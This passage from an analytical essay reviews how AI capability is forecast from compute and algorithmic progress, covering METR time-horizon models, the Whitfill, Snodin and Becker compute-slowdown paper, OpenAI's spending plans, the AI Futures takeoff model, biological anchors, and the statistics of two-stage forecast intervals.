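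He suggests running experiments that assign compute or methods at random, or using an instrument that changes compute without changing methods. The release date does not qualify, but a fire at a data centre might, if it forced one developer to train a smaller model than planned.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, dealt with part of the problem by giving each major developer its own constant, which removes lasting differences between developers. They used 809 non-reasoning models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and related scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, to compute, developer and three release periods. Methods shared across the field reduced the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first period and the last, or about 3.5-fold a year measured between the midpoints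 of those periods.

All of the shared improvement came between the first and second periods, and none between the second and third. The estimates also vary with the models included. Among the major developers' larger models, ten times the compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.47, compared with 1.10 among their smaller ones. Applying the paper's formula to each group implies that compute needs fell about 50-fold for the large models and 1.7-fold for the small ones over the same period. Each group has only 61 models, so much of this difference could be noise.

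Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier and that progress may slow significantly if compute growth does. They compare Llama 2 70B with GPT-4.5, which by their figures used nearly 5,000 times as much compute. With the full-sample slope of 0.79, that increase accounts for 2.9 units of log-odds, more than the entire improvement of 2.5. With the slope for large models, it accounts for only 1.7. The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is a third-party estimate, although the main conclusion held when they dropped all models with compute figures from that source.

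### How the estimates compare

| Source | Method | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 231 models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Ho and colleagues | Families with one recipe | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| Ho and colleagues | All models, date ignored | 2.7-fold (1.1 to 6.5) |
| Ho and colleagues | All models, compute and date | 20-fold (7 to 40) |
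| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Families, with time horizon as the outcome | 3.5-fold (2 to 37) |
| Mertens and colleagues | Periods and developers | About 3.5-fold |

The paper in the table's first row, the historical reference point, estimated that the compute needed for a given performance in predicting text halved every 8.4 months. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, that rate gives a gain of about 22,000-fold, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. The paper warns that a gain of that size was never observed directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still quotes a gain of roughly 2- to 6-fold a year from a 2024 study, which matches the interval in the table.

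Agreement between such estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four of them, including halving times of 8.4 months for language and 9 months for image recognition. But the language study took its method from the image study, so if developers' choices of compute bias one estimate, they may well bias the other, and averaging the two would not remove the shared bias.

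Comparing individual models directly avoids the regression but gives extremely noisy estimates. Ho and colleagues looked for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute, and found that the compute needed fell by between 2-fold and 400-fold a year. They note that GPT-5's fivefold saving over Grok 4, released a month earlier, would imply a 5¹²-fold improvement in a year, or about 244 million-fold, if it were treated as a monthly rate.

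### When progress depends on scale

All of these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by retraining small models with and without particular innovations. Most saved little. Together they reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten, and their combined gain was smaller than the product of their separate gains.

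The exception was the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. The LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time, needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 2023 compute levels and estimated that the transformer's advantage there was 352-fold. Together with the other innovations, including a better way of dividing compute between model size and training text, this accounted for a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. Two changes whose benefits depend on scale contributed 88% of the logarithm of that gain.

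This is good evidence that scale matters, but the figure of 352 is much less certain. The largest models in the scaling experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, so the figure depends on extrapolating over several orders of magnitude.

In the mapping, a method of this kind raises k instead of adding to b. Suppose an old method has k = 0.15 and a new one has k = 0.20, and they perform equally well at some small amount of compute. At 100 times that compute, the old method would need 4.6 times as much compute as the new one to match it. At 10,000 times, it would need 22 times as much. A developer who adopts the new method and then increases compute 4.5-fold a year will see its advantage over the old method grow by 65% a year, even though it has invented nothing else and would show no progress if measured against the new method.

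Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern in their reconstruction. The efficiency of a series of increasingly large modern models rises by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't rise at all when measured against ordinary transformers. A forecaster who applies the 63% rate to a period of constant compute would be predicting gains that require more compute.

Scale dependence is hard to test for in data on published models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* reports that versions of its formula with exponents that changed over time predicted held-out models almost as well as the chosen version. Ho and colleagues wanted to compare progress at different fixed amounts of compute but had too few models. Zhang and colleagues found that attainable scores rose over time mainly in mathematics, which suggests that b also depends heavily on the capability measured.

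*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to exploit them. Capability would then stop improving soon after compute stopped growing, however good the algorithms became. That is probably too pessimistic as a forecast. Developers who expect more compute every year have good reason to look for methods that work well at scale, but if their compute were fixed, they would look for other kinds of improvement. We can't estimate from past data how much they would find.

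### Three forecasts of the same slowdown

Suppose compute growth slows from 4.5-fold to 2.1-fold a year, which cuts the yearly growth of ln F from 1.50 to 0.75. The first two rows below use the LLaMA 3.1 and LLaMA 2 values and assume that methods keep improving at their old pace. The third uses the LLaMA 2 values but assumes that progress in methods slows in proportion to compute growth. Each year, the horizon grows by a factor of exp(3.69 × the yearly gain in score).

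| Assumption | Gain in score per year, old trend | After the slowdown | Growth of time horizon per year | Over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.12, b = 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 6.1-fold | 230-fold |
| k = 0.20, b = 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 4.5-fold | 94-fold |
| Methods slow with compute | 0.56 | 0.28 | 2.8-fold | 22-fold |

A horizon of one eight-hour day would become about 45 working weeks in the first case, 19 in the second and four and a half in the third. On the old trend, it would have grown 500- to 620-fold, to roughly 100 to 125 working weeks. If compute stopped growing, the horizon would still grow 84-fold in three years in the first case and 18-fold in the second, but it would not grow in the third.

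Switching from one model family's k to the other's changes the three-year forecast by a factor of 2.4. Assuming that progress in methods depends on compute changes it by a factor of 4.2. Better estimates of k from model families wouldn't settle whether that assumption is right, because comparisons within a family hold methods fixed and so measure only the direct benefit of a larger training run. If developers also need compute for the experiments that lead to better methods, a compute slowdown would slow progress in methods, and comparisons within a family can't measure that effect.

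The dependence could also be partial. If k = 0.20 and only half of b slows with compute, the score rises by 0.35 units a year and the horizon grows about 46-fold in three years.

Forecasters should take k and b from the same analysis. Combining the k of 0.20 from LLaMA 2 with the b of 0.40 from LLaMA 3.1 would give an old trend of 0.70 units a year, well above the actual 0.55, and the forecast would be too high even without a slowdown. If the two values come from different studies, forecasters can check whether kg + b matches the growth in scores over the period when compute grew at g.

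## Projecting AI capabilities from planned compute

Better methods come largely from experiments, and experiments need compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, November 2025) bases a forecast on this idea. If progress in methods depends on compute, a company's planned spending on compute is enough to predict how fast time horizons will grow.

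### The two equations

The symbols below are the paper's, so C now stands for training compute instead of a capability score.

Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

- Y is the 50% time horizon, in minutes.
- C is training compute and E is the compute used for experiments, both in FLOP.
- A is the algorithmic multiplier. It doubles when better methods give the same result from half the training compute. The product AC is called effective compute.
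- F is the mapping from effective compute to time horizon. The paper assumes only that it is smooth.
- t is time in years, so dA/dt is the speed at which methods improve.
- λ measures how much extra experimental compute speeds up that improvement. If λ is 1, twice the compute gives twice the speed.
- β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves its percentage growth at a given level of experimental compute.

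The second equation is a standard model of how economies produce ideas, except that the usual input is researchers and here it is compute.

### From compute growth to horizon growth

Write g for the yearly increase in a quantity's natural logarithm, so that 4.5-fold growth is g = 1.50. Let γ be the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. Effective compute is A times C, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs, and

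g_Y = γ (g_C + g_A)

Next we need g_A. Dividing the second equation by A gives

g_A ∝ E^λ / A^β

This growth rate stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which means λg_E = βg_A. If A grows faster than that, the bottom outpaces the top and g_A falls. If A grows more slowly, g_A rises. In the long run, therefore,

g_A = (λ/β) g_E

The paper then assumes that training and experiments keep fixed shares of total research compute, so all three grow at the same rate g. Substituting gives

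g_Y = γ (1 + λ/β) g

The horizon and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2018 to 2025. If g_Y and g were constant, γ must have been constant too, which makes F a power law: Y is proportional to (AC)^γ. Assuming F remains one, horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, and the forecasting rule is

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

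The forecaster doesn't need to estimate γ, λ or β, because the ratio of past growth rates already includes their effects. This is the same ratio of slopes as before, and using it is valid only if date affects the horizon solely through compute. This condition is built into the second equation as an assumption, since methods improve only as fast as experimental compute allows.

### Two simplifications in the rule

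The long-run formula for g_A leaves out the adjustment after compute growth changes. The paper gives this adjustment a half-life of months while compute grows quickly. Near the steady state, the half-life is ln 2/(λg_E) years. With λ = 1, this is five and a half months if experimental compute grows 4.5-fold a year, but almost four years if it grows by 20% a year.

Suppose λ and β are both 1 and all compute stops growing after years of 4.5-fold annual growth. The rule predicts no further growth in the horizon. But the company can keep running experiments on its existing compute, which raises A 5.5-fold over three years according to the second equation. With the paper's estimate of γ, 0.454, the horizon roughly doubles, compared with 60-fold growth on the old trend. The rule therefore exaggerates the effect of a sharp slowdown during its first years, though the gain it misses is small relative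 to the old trend.

The assumption of fixed shares could cause a larger error. The paper gives two conditions under which it is harmless and calls both plausible. Either training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, or experiments' share of research compute is about λ/β times training's share. But elsewhere the paper sets λ/β to 0.95 and assumes that training takes a tenth of research compute. Experiments' share would then be 0.9, while the second condition requires it to be about 0.095, so the rule depends on the equal growth rates.

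If training compute grew 4.5-fold in a year and experimental compute only doubled, the two equations would initially give a growth rate of 2.16γ. Applying the rule to total research compute gives 1.51γ, which is 30% too low. A company that responds to a slowdown by protecting its largest training runs could therefore do better than the rule predicts, at least for a while.

### The data and the check on model families

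Whitfill and his co-authors estimated past growth rates from OpenAI alone, because more data on both compute and horizons were available for it than for other developers. They reconstructed its research spending from tax filings and Epoch AI's data, leaving out the cost of running models for customers. To convert dollars to FLOP, they had to make some guesses about which chips OpenAI used, what it paid for them and how fully it used them. On a logarithmic scale, compute and horizon rose along nearly parallel lines, so the ratio in the forecasting rule is close to 1.

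They also checked whether F looks like a power law. Within a model family, A is fixed, so the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope for every family. They tested this on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, inferring most of the horizons from benchmark scores. For the Llama models, they also ran METR's tasks directly, though less carefully than METR normally does.

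A single slope for all 30 data points had an R² of 0.906, relative to a baseline that gave each combination of model family and benchmark only its own average. The trend levelled off at the top, possibly because Meta had trained every Llama 3.1 model on the same text. To correct for this, the authors replaced each model's compute with the amount needed to reach the same loss under the best split between model size and text, which raised the R² to 0.949.

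The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of compute, but the authors don't consider two families decisive. The check also tests only the first equation. Any model with a constant γ would pass it, including one in which methods improve at the same speed regardless of compute, so the claim that a compute slowdown slows methods in proportion remains untested.

### How long the delays are

The paper estimated future compute from OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. It assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate and that compute growth after 2030 would stay at its 2029–2030 rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at close to its earlier pace until about 2028, then more slowly.

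The best AI system then reaches a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, it reaches that horizon seven years later than the simple trend implies. The authors describe the scenario as mainly illustrative. They also released a web tool that converts any compute path into a horizon forecast.

The delay is longer at 80% because those horizons are shorter, so more of the growth towards one month has to happen after the slowdown. Suppose horizon growth falls to a third of its old rate at the start of 2028. A milestone due at the start of 2029 would arrive three years after the slowdown instead of one, a delay of two years. A milestone due at the start of 2030 would arrive six years after the slowdown instead of two, a delay of four years.

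A curved mapping makes the delays longer. When the family data were refitted with a curve in which γ can change as compute grows, γ fell and the R² rose from 0.949 to 0.972. With this curve, a one-week horizon at 50% success arrives seven years later than the trend suggests, compared with two years later for the straight line. Yet the slightly better fit is weak evidence about the curve's shape beyond the data. According to press coverage of METR's measurements, models had already reached a horizon of about a working week by November 2026, earlier than either version predicted.

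### Researchers, human and artificial

The main model leaves out research labour. The authors consider it plausible that compute is the main bottleneck, and the assumption keeps the relation between compute and horizon simple. In an appendix they add human researchers, with α as labour's weight among the inputs to research:

g_Y = γ [(1 + (λ/β)(1 − α)) g + (λ/β) α g_L]

Here g_L is the growth rate of the research workforce. The values α = 0.67 and λ/β = 0.95 come from earlier estimates for OpenAI, whose staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year. With these values, halving compute growth slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so hiring makes little difference. If a shortage of money slows hiring as well, the slowdown moves back towards 50%.

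AI systems that do research could make a much larger difference. The paper states that its main model excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster without additional compute. It claims accuracy for its forecast only until such a process begins. This is a serious limitation for a forecast that extends into the 2030s, because systems with a one-month horizon might do a good deal of AI research themselves.

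In the labour version, if research compute is initially growing 4.5-fold a year and g is then halved, the effective research workforce would have to grow about 7.5-fold a year instead of 1.6-fold to keep the horizon growing at its old pace. No company could hire people that quickly, but the number of AI researchers a company can run might grow that fast.

A singularity requires more than this, because progress has to accelerate while compute stays fixed. Suppose AI systems do all the research and each doubling of A multiplies the effective workforce by m. With the same values of α and λ/β, progress accelerates only if m exceeds about 3. If better methods only let the company run twice as many copies, m is 2 and progress slows. If they also make each copy a much better researcher, m could exceed 3.

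The threshold depends heavily on α, and in the formula researchers can substitute for experiments quite freely. If researchers would soon run out of useful work without more compute, even an m of 3 would be too low. So the objection doesn't refute the forecast, but a reader who expects AI systems to take over research should treat the forecast's dates as conditional on AI not doing so.

### OpenAI's plans have changed

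The compute path is the only input that has visibly changed since the paper appeared. In September 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected to spend more than $150 billion on computing from 2025 through 2030, while The Information reported $350 billion in a headline that month. The two figures probably cover different costs.

By early 2026, OpenAI expected to spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030, including nearly $440 billion on training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026). In February, OpenAI publicly gave a compute target of around $600 billion. It raised its projection to $750 billion in July, according to Hess (2026), *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. A company presentation from the same month put computing and infrastructure at $856 billion. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI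 said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, warns that part of the increase to $856 billion may come from the broader category.

These totals include the cost of serving customers, which the model excludes, and the rule needs yearly growth rates, so we can combine several reports to estimate the cost of research compute in each year. The Decoder gives training costs of $32 billion for 2026 and about $65 billion for 2027. OODA Loop's *An Inside Look at OpenAI and Anthropic’s Finances Ahead of Their IPOs* gives $121 billion for research computing in 2028. A news summary, *OpenAI doesn't expect to be profitable until at least 2030*, puts the cost slightly higher in 2029 and below $100 million in 2030, presumably a misprint for $100 billion.

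The table uses $125 billion for 2029 and $97 billion for 2030. The five years then add up to $440 billion, in line with the reported total, which suggests the reports describe the same plan. The last column assumes a dollar buys 40% more compute each year.

| Year | Spending on research compute | Growth in spending | Growth in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $32 billion | | |
| 2027 | $65 billion | 2.0-fold | 2.8-fold |
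| 2028 | $121 billion | 1.9-fold | 2.6-fold |
| 2029 | $125 billion | 1.03-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 2030 | $97 billion | 0.78-fold | 1.1-fold |

With a ratio of 1, the horizon grows by the same factor as compute, about 12-fold from 2026 to 2030. A seven-month doubling time would give 116-fold growth over the same period.

OpenAI's higher spending in the next few years should bring the nearer milestones forward compared with the September 2025 plan. The distant milestones may come later, because the paper's method extends the 2029–2030 growth rate indefinitely. At 1.09-fold a year, the unrounded figure for 2030, the horizon would take more than eight years to double. If compute instead grew after 2030 at its average pace for 2026 to 2030, the horizon would double about every 14 months. One planned dip in spending, four years ahead, therefore affects the long-range forecast more than any of the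 measured data. If a dollar bought only 20% more compute each year, the method would predict shrinking horizons, which is implausible because a company keeps its old models and methods.

The July increases probably move the forecast less than their size suggests. If research spending is 43% higher in every year, in line with the rise from $600 billion to $856 billion, growth rates between later years don't change, so the horizon is 43% longer throughout. That brings milestones forward by less than four months on a seven-month doubling time, and by about a year at the slower growth of 2029. The effect would be much larger if OpenAI put the extra money into research in 2029 and 2030, but the reports don't give a yearly breakdown.

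The latest figures are for cash burn, which is hard to convert into compute. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) gives $45 billion for 2026 and $40 billion for 2027, compared with $25 billion and $57 billion in the early-2026 forecast. The two-year total has barely changed, but expected revenue for 2027 has risen from about $62 billion to $105 billion. Revenue plus burn roughly equals the company's total spending, which for 2027 has risen from $119 billion to $145 billion. OpenAI may therefore have more compute than it planned, even though it expects to burn less cash that year. Partners also finance part of the construction, as Stan notes, and their spending doesn't appear in OpenAI's cash flow.

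Plans for the next year or two are more reliable than plans for 2030. OpenAI's projected cash burn for 2028 rose from $11 billion to $47 billion and then to $85 billion within about a year. Compute also takes time to build, and larger projects take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates one to two years for a $3 billion data centre, two to three for one costing $10 billion to $30 billion, and four to five for new chip factories at an investment of around $300 billion. A company has therefore already had to commit to most of the compute it will use in 2027, but it can still cancel or enlarge its projects for 2030.

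A forecast based on one company's plans is also of little use for predicting the frontier if that company falls behind. OpenAI could slow down while a competitor continues on the old trend, and the competitor's models would then set the longest horizon in the world.

### Assuming how hard each doubling will be

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) also converts effective compute into METR's time horizon, but it doesn't assume the power law. Users choose whether each doubling of the horizon needs the same proportional increase in effective compute as the last, a larger one, or a smaller one. The model forecasts how far AI systems will be able to automate and speed up AI software research over time. One milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI system that could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company.

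Suppose the next doubling takes half an order of magnitude of effective compute, and each later doubling takes r times as much as the one before, measured in orders of magnitude. The total for n doublings is

0.5 × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

or simply 0.5n if r is 1.

| Doublings | r = 0.9 | r = 1 | r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| 20 | 4.4 | 10.0 | 28.6 |

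After four doublings the three paths are at most 0.6 orders of magnitude apart, a gap that noise in the measurements could easily hide. After twenty they are far apart. With r = 0.9, the total increase in effective compute needed never exceeds five orders of magnitude, however many doublings there are, so the projected horizon becomes infinite at that point. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and methods improve 3.5-fold, effective compute reaches that point in about four years.

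The model's creators prefer r below 1 because they expect AI systems eventually to beat people at tasks of every length. The horizon must then reach infinity at a finite date, which an exponential never does. This argument is reasonable for the curve's eventual shape, but it doesn't establish when the curve should start to bend. They admit that the argument also depends on what an extremely long horizon means.

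The choice strongly affects the dates. With the parameters of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's creators, the median date for the Automated Coder is 2029. A pure exponential with everything else unchanged gives 2034, or 2030 with the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months. Kokotajlo suspects that this faster pace came from a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and that it will fall back once reinforcement learning takes up most of the training compute.

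The model also requires an estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need. Kokotajlo asks whether a horizon of one month at 80% success would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years. These horizons are about ten doublings apart, which would take more than three years at four months per doubling and about six years at seven.

Of this model's inputs, METR's horizons are measured, and past compute and workforce growth are at least estimated from data. The model relies on judgement for the change in difficulty from one doubling to the next, the horizon required for an Automated Coder, and much of how AI systems speed up research. Its creators say that only some of the parameters rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

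Unlike the main model of Whitfill and his co-authors, this one lets AI systems contribute to research, so progress can speed up further progress. Under the parameters of Eli Lifland, another of the model's creators, AI systems' judgement about which research to pursue does not improve enough in the median case to keep progress accelerating once research is fully automated, and each doubling of the research speed-up takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations, however, successive doublings take less time.

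Changes to the model's design have shifted its forecast dates more than new data have. Its median for a closely related milestone, the superhuman coder, is three to five years later than in the same group's April 2025 model. Of the five-year difference, about two years come from assuming that AI speeds up research less before full automation, one from projecting slower growth in compute and staff, one from counting experimental compute as an input, and one from updated parameter estimates. In January 2026 the group corrected a chart, which made the new dates slightly later still.

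Lifland also moves the model's median, from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for errors he hasn't found and for possible shortages of training data.

### Using the brain as the reference point

Before METR's measurements existed, forecasters had no series that connected compute to broad capability. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors used the human brain instead. She estimated the compute needed to train a system comparable to the brain, then projected when developers could afford that much. She counted better methods as additional compute. Her median date for transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's, was 2050.

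The mapping in such a forecast is a threshold X*, the amount of effective compute above which the target has been reached. No system had crossed the threshold, so there was no overlapping data from which to estimate X*. Forecasters could extrapolate measured trends in hardware prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency, but they relied on judgement about the brain for the value of X* and for the premise that a comparable amount of training compute would be enough.

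An error in X* shifts the forecast date less when the trend stage projects faster growth. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and better methods contribute a further factor of 3.5, effective compute gains 1.2 orders of magnitude a year. Raising X* a thousandfold then delays the forecast by two and a half years. If effective compute gained only 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, the same change would delay it by ten years.

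*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes brain-based forecasts as having a surprisingly good record. In about 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each compared computers with the brain's operations per second and predicted that human-level AI would arrive in the late 2020s. But Hans Moravec used a similar comparison in 1988 to predict 2010, and in 1999 he changed his prediction to 2040. The record looks good mainly if we count the forecasts that now seem plausible, and we can't score even those until human-level AI arrives.

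A later model by Tom Davidson kept the brain-based threshold and added the effect of AI systems on research. Its median forecast was originally 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and updating the model with newer data moved the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The revision corrected the trend stage but did not change the guess about the brain.

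## Putting an interval on the forecast

Updating Davidson's model moved its median date by about ten years. Readers need an interval to judge how wrong such a date could be. In a two-stage forecast, the interval has to allow for errors in both the extrapolated proxy and the mapping.

### The variance of a two-stage forecast

Take a straight-line mapping:

Y = a + βX + e

Here e is the distance of an individual system above or below the line, and its variance is σ². The forecaster has an estimated slope β̂ and a forecast proxy value X̂. Let v be the error in the slope, so that β = β̂ + v, and let u be the error in the proxy forecast, so that X = X̂ + u. Multiplying out gives

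βX = β̂X̂ + X̂v + β̂u + uv

The first term is part of the forecast and the other three are errors. If u, v and e are unrelated and average zero, their variances add up:

variance of the forecast error = σ² + V + β̂² Var(X) + Var(β) Var(X)

Var(X) is the variance of u, and Var(β) is the variance of v. V is the variance of the fitted line's height at X̂, which combines the slope error with the error in a. For n shared cases, *Statistical Inference* (2016) gives

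V = σ² (1/n + (X̂ − X̄)² / S)

where X̄ is the average proxy value of those cases and S is the sum of their squared distances from it.

- σ² is the scatter of individual systems. It is the same at every distance, and more data don't reduce it.
- V is smallest at the centre of the data and grows with the square of the distance from it. More shared cases reduce it.
- β̂² Var(X) is the proxy's forecast error, converted into units of the target. It grows with the length of the forecast, because an error in the trend's slope adds up year after year.
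- Var(β) Var(X) comes from getting the slope and the proxy wrong together. It also grows with the length of the forecast but is usually small.

Suppose Y is measured in doublings and the mapping's slope is 0.10 doublings per point. The forecaster fitted the mapping to 25 models whose proxy values have a standard deviation of 8 points. σ is 0.5 doublings. The proxy is now 10 points above the centre of the data and rises by 10 points a year. Its forecast has a standard error of 1.5 points for each year ahead.

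| Part of the variance | 1 year ahead | 3 years ahead | 6 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter, σ² | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Fitted line, V | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.78 |
| Proxy forecast, β̂² Var(X) | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| Both together, Var(β) Var(X) | 0.0004 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| Total | 0.35 | 0.72 | 1.85 |
| 95% interval, factor either way | 2.2 | 3.2 | 6.3 |

Scatter makes up most of the variance after one year but only about a seventh after six.

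Econometricians have known about the proxy terms since at least 1971, when Feldstein's *The Error of Forecast in Econometric Models when the Forecast-Period Exogenous Variables are Stochastic* gave formulas for the standard error of a forecast with uncertain inputs, both for a single equation and for a system of equations.

### Why standard intervals are too narrow

Statistical software often computes only the first two terms. *Forecast Basics*, a page in the manual for the econometrics program EViews, lists scatter and coefficient error as the two sources of forecast error and tells users to supply valid future values for the inputs. Counting only those two sources in the example above would give a factor of 4.0 after six years instead of 6.3. For some equations, including those fitted by nonlinear least squares, EViews also ignores coefficient error. Ericsson and Marquez (1989) observed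 that forecasters usually counted only future disturbances. In the example, that would give a factor of 2.0 however far ahead the forecast went.

Tashman, Bakken and Buzas (2000) say that standard intervals are too narrow mainly because they omit proxy error. They derived approximate formulas for the variance and, in a case study, also estimated it directly by making forecasts from a series of past dates and measuring the error of each. The two methods gave consistent results. Measured errors include the effects of every source of error, even those the forecaster hasn't thought of. But an AI capability trend that starts in 2023 contains hardly any separate three-year periods, so direct measurement works mainly for AI forecasts of a few months.

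Besides proxy error, intervals can be too narrow because statistical models often predict new data less accurately than their fit to the old data would suggest (Chatfield, *Prediction Intervals*, 1998). Estimating σ from the models used to fit the line will therefore tend to make even the first term too small.

### When the proxy makes the forecast worse

If the proxy is hard enough to forecast, we can forecast the target better without it. Suppose the target depends on economic growth with β = 0.5 and σ² = 1, and growth varies around its long-run average with a variance of 4. A forecaster who assumes average growth makes errors with a variance of 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 2. Another uses a published growth forecast that typically misses by 2.5 points, so its mean squared error (MSE) is 6.25. Ignoring coefficient error, the variance of this forecaster's errors is 1 + 0.25 × 6.25 = 2.56.

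According to *On the usefulness of macroeconomic forecasts as inputs to forecasting models* (Ashley, 1983), for a variety of models, including a proxy makes the target forecast worse if the MSE of the proxy forecast exceeds the variance of the proxy itself. Ashley found that macroeconomic forecasts more than a quarter or two ahead commonly had errors this large. *A Note on Forecasting with Econometric Models* (Allen, 1984) accordingly recommends dropping explanatory variables that can only be forecast badly. With a short record, the MSE could exceed the variance by chance, so *Testing for the usefulness of forecasts* (2011) later turned the criterion into formal statistical tests.

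A proxy that fails the test may still contain useful information. Ashley also considers that the fault may lie in putting the forecast straight into the equation. If the growth forecast's errors are unrelated to actual growth, moving the forecast 61% of the way back to the average reduces its MSE from 6.25 to 2.44 and the variance of the target forecast to 1.61, which is lower than either of the other two.

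Replacing an unknown input with its average is reasonable for something like the weather over a long period, and *Long-term prediction intervals with many covariates* (2020) does much the same with wind and temperature. Using the average makes no sense for the level of training compute, which has a strong trend. A forecast of such a proxy is more naturally compared with simply assuming average growth. Suppose yearly growth in compute has varied around its average by 0.15 powers of ten, and forecasts based on companies' plans typically miss by 0.20. Assuming average growth would then be more accurate, and if the forecaster assumes that, a one-step forecast would work just as well.

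### When the two stages share errors

The variance formula assumes that the errors are uncorrelated. If the slope error v is correlated with the proxy error u, we have to add approximately 2β̂(X̂ − X̄) Cov(u, v) to the variance. If the scatter e is correlated with the proxy error, we have to add 2β̂ Cov(u, e).

The correlation between u and v can be negative when both stages share data. Both stages of the October 2028 forecast use the same capability scores. If the fitting procedure stretched that scale by 10%, the trend would be 10% too steep and the mapping about 9% too shallow, and the two errors would cancel. In the example, a correlation of −0.5 narrows the six-year interval from a factor of 6.3 to a factor of 4.1, and a correlation of +0.5 widens it to a factor of 9.1.

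A shock that affects both stages is more likely to widen the interval. For example, a new training method could raise capability scores above their trend and also make time horizons longer than those scores imply. Past data may contain only one or two such events, so a forecaster usually has to assume a value for the covariance between the two stages' errors.

### The interval for October 2028

Ho and colleagues give their forecast of 17 weeks a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks, so the upper end is 11.5 times the lower. Their interval for the trend, 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, produces almost the same ratio over three years:

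exp(3.69 × 3 × (0.67 − 0.45)) = 11.4

The two ends of the interval match as well. Starting from GPT-5's score of 2.65, the slow trend reaches 4.00, which converts to 2.6 calendar weeks, and the fast trend reaches 4.66, which converts to 29.9. The published interval therefore seems to treat the mapping as exact and ignore scatter. Where the paper presents the mapping, it gives the coefficients and R² but no standard errors. At the central trend of 0.55, the same calculation gives 7.9 calendar weeks, or 33 working weeks of 40 hours, instead of the published 17.

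To see how much the missing terms could matter, we have to assume some values: a standard error of 0.35 for the mapping's slope of 3.69, a distance of 2.4 units between the forecast score and the centre of the data, and a σ of 0.5 on the natural-log scale.

| Source of error | Standard deviation (log horizon) | Share of variance | 95% interval on its own, factor either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend slope | 3.69 × 0.168 = 0.62 | 29% | 3.4 |
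| Mapping slope (assumed) | 0.35 × 2.4 = 0.84 | 52% | 5.2 |
| Scatter (assumed) | 0.50 | 19% | 2.7 |
| Both slopes together | 0.35 × 0.168 = 0.06 | 0.3% | 1.1 |
| All four | 1.16 | 100% | 9.7 |

The standard error of the forecast score is 0.168, three times that of the yearly trend. On these assumptions, the interval runs from 3.4 to about 320 working weeks, compared with 11 to 126 from the trend alone. Uncertainty in the mapping contributes more than half of the variance, and the published interval leaves it out.

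The assumed values are at least consistent with each other and with the published fit. Ho and colleagues fitted the mapping to about 60% of roughly 26 models, or 16. The scores of the 17 models they list as examples have a standard deviation of 0.36. If the fitted models' scores had the same spread, a scatter of 0.5 would give the slope a standard error of 0.5/(0.36 × √16) = 0.35 and an R² of about 0.88, close to the 0.85 they found on held-out models. The distance of 2.4 may be slightly too large. If the fitted models had the same average score as the listed ones, 2.1, the distance would be 2.2 and the overall factor would fall from 9.7 to 8.8.

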